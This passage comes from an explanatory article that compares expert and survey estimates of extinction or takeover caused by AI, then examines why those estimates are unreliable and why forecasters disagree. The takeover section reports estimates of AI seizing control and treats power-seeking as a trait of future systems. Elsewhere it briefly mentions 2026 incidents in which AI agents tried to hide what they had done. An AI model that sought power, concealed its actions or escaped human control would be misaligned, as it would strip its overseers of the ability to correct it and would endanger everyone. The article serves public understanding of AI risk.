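| Sept. 2026 | Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Sept. 2026 | Nanda | AI causes human extinction | None given | At least 10% |
| Sept. 2026 | Irving | AI causes human extinction | None given | About 50% |
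| Sept. 2026 | Marcus Williams | AI causes human extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Within three years | 70%, reportedly |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts, superforecasters and public | AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event | 2050 | 62%, 70% and 35% |
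| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | At least four of the ten largest economies are authoritarian | 2040 | About 25% with rapid progress |
| Feb. 2026 | 59 leaders in existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% (mean 34%) |
| Late 2025 | 272 experts (Delphi) | Over a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks (mean) |
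| Oct. 2023 | AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None, or 100 years | 5%; 10% if the question mentions loss of control |
| April–May 2023 | 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 20% and 0.12% |
| April–May 2023 | The same | AI causes extinction, a major population decline or very low well-being | 1,000 years | 40% and 30% |
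| June–Oct. 2022 | AI experts and superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 12% and 2.13% |
| June–Oct. 2022 | The same | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 3% and 0.38% |
| Published 2021 | 75 safety and governance researchers | Which scenario caused an existential catastrophe, assuming AI caused one | None | No agreement |

Few of these rows are directly comparable. The closest match is between the 2022 tournament and the 2026 panel, which share a definition of catastrophe and a deadline. AI experts gave 12% in 2022, and the panel's experts gave 10% in 2026, even assuming rapid progress. These figures show no increase in experts' concern over four years of fast progress. However, the two groups were different people, and the tournament included few AI experts. The panel also answered before the public warnings of September.

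The leaders surveyed in February 2026 and the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 both estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. The leaders' estimate was 25%, five times the researchers' 5%, for a slightly shorter period. The leaders' question also covered causes other than AI, but those would have to be very likely to explain the gap, so most of it probably reflects who took part.

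Other rows can be checked for consistency even though the outcomes differ. If AI kills everyone within a few years, it also kills more than 10% of humanity, so this kind of extinction can't be more likely than catastrophe. Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within a decade therefore conflicts with the panel's median estimate of a 5% chance of AI catastrophe by 2050 if progress is rapid. The leaders' 25% doesn't necessarily conflict with the panel's 10%, because humanity could lose control of its future without mass deaths.

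### Takeovers and coups

Most surveys combine AI takeover with other dangers or measure only its possible results. Direct estimates come mainly from individuals. Joseph Carlsmith, for example, first estimated about a 5% chance by 2070 and later more than 10%. In 2026 Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt thinks a takeover would have a 25% chance of leading to human extinction within 300 years, and Shlegeris mostly agreed. Multiplying the two estimates gives about a 9% chance of extinction through takeover. So although Shlegeris's estimate for takeover is far higher than Hubinger's minimum for extinction, the two men may not disagree much.

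The 2023 survey of AI researchers provides indirect evidence about the risk of AI takeover. Respondents considered 11 traits that at least some leading AI systems might have in 2043, and only one, taking actions to gain power, had a median below "even chance". Most theories of AI takeover rely on this trait. However, the researchers were divided about it, and many had probably never seen a system do anything of the kind by 2023.

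Direct estimates are even scarcer for AI-enabled coups, and none of the surveys in the table includes a probability that someone will use AI to seize a country. The closest forecast is the 2026 panel's, on authoritarian backsliding in the world's ten largest economies. Two of them, China and Russia, currently count as authoritarian in the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, and the median expert expected the number to stay at about two through 2040. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports that if AI progress is rapid, there is a roughly 25% chance that two of the other eight will join them and a 5% chance that the total reaches five or more. Experts who expected more backsliding argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression.

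The forecast covers how countries are governed, regardless of how they came to be governed that way, so it could count a democracy that became authoritarian through ordinary politics, with AI playing little part. A coup in a smaller country, or in China, which is already counted, would not change the total. A coup in the United States might be the most dangerous of all, but it alone would raise the total only to three, which is too few to meet the test.

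The Delphi study's 18% estimate for centralization of power is even less specific. The study's description of this risk includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and an outcome could count as catastrophic because of economic damage alone. A permanent dictatorship would also count, at the same severity level as a million deaths, though Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths.

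Other surveys measure concern. In one from 2023, 73% of AI researchers thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years. The same percentage thought so about dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses. The researchers may have been concerned because they thought these outcomes were likely or because they thought they would be terrible, and the answers don't show which.

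At the 2026 summit, 43 of the 59 leaders wanted more effort on preventing people from using AI to take over. On average, the leaders leaned slightly toward less effort on takeover by misaligned AI. This needn't mean they consider human takeover more likely, since they may share Davidson's view that extra effort does more good on the more neglected problem.

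## How far the estimates can be trusted

A probability for something that has never happened expresses a person's confidence, since there are no past cases to count. Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Someone who shares his view should think extinction more likely than drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. Such numbers make it easier to compare people's beliefs and to check whether one person's beliefs are consistent. It is much less clear whether a government should act on them.

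### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. They note that an insurer can justify a probability to a sceptic with the accident records of similar drivers. For extinction by AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely developers are to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

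A forecaster can also calculate from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids larger than any that people have seen hit the Earth, because thousands of small impacts show how quickly the frequency falls as size increases. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI companies and governments, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%.

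Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good track record is almost no evidence of skill with very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. The second forecaster would put a one-in-a-million danger at 1%, which is ten thousand times too high.

If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters disagree about only one event in a hundred, and luck easily hides the difference in their scores. Let *ε* be the 1% floor. With a common scoring rule, the logarithmic score, the number of forecasts needed to be 95% sure of identifying the better forecaster is on the order of

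$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^4} = 100{,}000{,}000$$

This assumes that they forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, much of the luck would cancel out, and by a rough calculation about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. That is still far too many to collect in practice, since the whole tournament had 172 questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% for something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a number near the top of their range. But a high average can still be correct. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, gets a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI and warns that such averages mislead when the uncertainty is very wide. An average of 1.6% could come from a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that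 it is 15%. The average is what matters for a decision made today, but for planning research it is more important to find out which of the two risks is right.

### Replies to the case against

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can sensibly assign probabilities to unique events, but they object that a government must justify restricting people's freedom with more than a hunch. AI Impacts answers that governments can't avoid guessing, because leaving a technology alone is a bet that the danger is small. Without a trustworthy model, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people may be better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, defends probabilities as a complement to scenarios and other tools.

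In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander objected that uncertainty also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they could be confident about that. Englander liked their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought the policies should also help if the risk is high. This is a strong reply to their policy conclusion, though it doesn't make any of the estimates more reliable.

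The estimates also depend on what forecasters assume people will do about the risk. For an asteroid, we can calculate the risk if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of building a product. Some forecasters state their assumptions. Marcus Williams, for example, gave 70% on the assumption that there would be no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Others don't say what they assume. A person might give a low number because they expect a huge safety effort, and a government that found the number reassuring might then cancel that effort.

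Officials can also misread a number even when its meaning is clear. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that her P(doom) of 15% made her an optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded to the warnings of September 2026 in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They argue that society should identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and build defences against each. They did not offer a rival estimate, and The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) reports that they did not respond directly to Hubinger's 10%. They expect extra money to do more good if companies spend it on controlling AI agents than on aligning them. They also think the summer's incidents support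 their view that problems will become visible early, because the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done.

They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. Refusing to give a number didn't keep them from being wrong, and it makes their errors harder to measure than a forecaster's.

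### What the questions take for granted

Mentioning loss of control seems to have doubled the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and other changes in wording may matter far more. AI Impacts describes an experiment by the tournament's organizers in which some people saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their extinction estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

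AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its survey. It knows of only one study that has found the effect, and the lower answers aren't necessarily better. If "5%" meant a tiny fraction of 1%, it is also unclear what the many people who answered 10% or 50% meant. And researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures than those who hadn't. These points are reasonable, but they don't explain why a few examples could change people's answers so much.

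Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. If respondents don't expect such machines, their answers to questions that assume them don't show how worried they are.

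This criticism fits the question about the long-run effects of such machines, but it fits the main extinction question less well. That question is only about "future AI advances", so anyone who expected those advances to be modest could have answered 0%. Dietterich's broader complaint is harder to answer. He thinks few respondents do a careful risk analysis, and they don't have to justify their numbers.

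Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it, partly because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. But naming a cause also affects the answers, since the version of the question that named one got the higher median.

### Who answers, and what comes to mind

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. Half of those who did gave an estimate of at least 5%, so the survey shows only that 7% or 8% of everyone contacted did so. To make the sample more representative, AI Impacts paid respondents $50 and described the topic in its invitation as "the future of AI progress". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored the invitation, as she does most requests from strangers. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard.

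The best evidence against a serious bias comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken the survey out of fear of extinction, and their median was also 5%. That makes it less likely that worried activists produced the result. But it also means that people who had hardly considered the question gave the same median answer as everyone else, which is some reason to doubt that the answer reflects expertise.

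A University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers for their main worry about AI, and deliberately did not ask for probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied scientists' views are. RAI UK gives the full results for 3,718 answers, which the team sorted by hand.

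| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Other misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

The widely quoted 3% counts only people listed under existential risk. Someone who feared a permanent loss of control might be counted under alignment or disempowerment instead. Few of those who named misuse described a particular case, so they could have meant anything from spam to an engineered pandemic. Even on a generous count, existential danger is the main worry of a minority.

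O'Donovan and colleagues' survey is larger than AI Impacts' but had a response rate of only 4%, according to AI Impacts, which was defending its own work. Because of low response rates, neither survey can safely be taken to represent the whole profession, though a low rate doesn't prove bias.

### How much the experts know about the argument

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Of these, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet according to the paper's summary, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind most arguments that AI systems would seek power. The detailed results suggest that more had heard of it. The 21% seem to be those who knew the idea at least fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only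 the name.

The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Field concludes that people who want to explain AI safety should start with its basic concepts. Unfamiliarity may well explain some of the scepticism, but the connection could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship on the subject. Knowing a field's concepts also doesn't show that its claims are true, and someone can have thought about whether a machine would resist being switched off without knowing the term for it.

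The 78% is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the same survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks from advanced AI, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. They may think a danger is exaggerated and still want someone to work on it. Field's survey had only 111 respondents and a 10% response rate, so it is better evidence of how beliefs relate to each other than of how common they are.

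### The forecasters' record on AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
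| Score on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these were four independent tests, multiplying the probabilities would favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four results reflect the same leap in language models, so they are closer to a single test, which would favor their view by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

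Forecasters had been similarly surprised in a 2021 contest run by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. They expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57.1% within a year, and it reached 67.5%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that machine-learning researchers had improved by the contest's second year, while superforecasters continued to guess too low. People can learn from a test score that arrives every year, but they get no such feedback on forecasts of extinction.

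Underestimating progress doesn't necessarily mean underestimating catastrophe. Let *a* be the chance that someone builds extremely powerful AI this century, and *b* the chance that it causes extinction if they do. Leaving out weaker systems, the risk is

$$P = a \times b$$

Fast progress is a reason to raise *a*, which can't go above 100%. The superforecasters' median for extinction was 0.38%. If they had put *a* at 50%, becoming certain of powerful AI would only double their estimate, to 0.76%. To reach the AI experts' 3% this way, their initial *a* would have to be about 13% or less. The groups therefore probably differ mostly on *b*, and test scores provide little evidence about *b*. Fast progress might also raise *b*, if the 2026 panel is right that it leaves too little time to adapt.

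The tournament's other results don't show which group to believe. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both greatly overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was about 60 times too high. Individuals did no better than the simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. That rule would also be right about extinction in every year before it happened. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and how high they thought the long-term risks were.

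Forecasters who are more worried about AI have predicted its abilities well. Epoch AI examined predictions for 2025 by 421 people, most of whom saw a substantial risk of extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were much less accurate about AI's effects on the world, which anyone forecasting a catastrophe has to predict. They expected three leading companies to reach $16 billion in annualized revenue, about half the true figure, and they overestimated by more than a factor of three how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

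### Why months of debate changed few minds

Few participants in the tournament changed their minds, even though they had good reasons to listen to one another. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages over four months, with incentives for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone and then discussed the questions within their own group, either experts or superforecasters. Some also earned rewards for predicting their peers' answers, because forecasts for 2100 could not be checked in time to reward accuracy.

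Narayanan and Kapoor think this happened because there was hardly any evidence that could change them, so people kept the beliefs they had arrived with. The arithmetic of updating supports this explanation. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, and evidence multiplies them:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of the evidence if doom is coming}}{\text{chance of the evidence if it isn't}}$$

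In the institute's 2023 study, the final medians were 20% for worried participants and 0.12% for sceptics. If both groups then saw an incident that they agreed was three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that was not, the worried group should move to 43% and the sceptics to 0.36%. The gap between them would more than double, from about 20 percentage points to about 42, even though both groups had reasoned correctly from the same evidence. To bring the sceptics up to 20%, the incident would have to be about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe.

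People's beliefs about AI also support one another. Field found that respondents who saw future AI as a tool without its own goals tended to think that people could always switch it off and that others exaggerated the danger. Those who expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to take catastrophic risks more seriously. When an argument challenges only one of these beliefs, people can easily use the others to explain it away. The follow-up to the tournament traced many disagreements to general worldviews that had little to do with AI.

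Agreement among forecasters wouldn't have proved much either. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people rewarded for predicting one another's answers could start from the first tournament's published medians. A later group might then agree more closely without learning anything new about AI.

### Disagreement about what would happen

Some of the disagreement may come from people imagining different futures. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an October 2026 meeting where a working group tried to list the conditions under which it would be acceptable to let AI systems design better AI systems, which would then design even better ones. The suggestions ranged from fixing security holes to making sure the resulting AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer, a computer scientist, concluded that the members had different ideas of what would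 happen once the process started.

The process might fizzle out. Conitzer thinks people had three levels of outcome in mind for the case where it doesn't. The AI might be a much stronger version of today's, still mostly confined to computers. It might run factories and robots, but for reasons people could follow. Or it might understand the world in ways people can't grasp, so that asking for our opinion would be like asking a dog where the family should move. Conitzer doesn't know how anyone would show which level to expect.

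An invented example shows how much depends on this.

| Outcome | Chance | Risk of existential catastrophe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process fizzles out | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Stronger AI, mostly on computers | 30% | 1% | 0.3% |
| AI that runs factories and robots | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| AI beyond human understanding | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Total | 100% | | 7.3% |

Moving ten percentage points from the second row to the fourth raises the total to 12.2%. A forecaster could make that change after a conversation, without any new evidence about AI.

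Conitzer thinks this confusion is a reason not to start the process until people can think clearly about the outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that nobody can justify a numerical estimate, but they put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI, while Conitzer would put it on the companies that want to go ahead.
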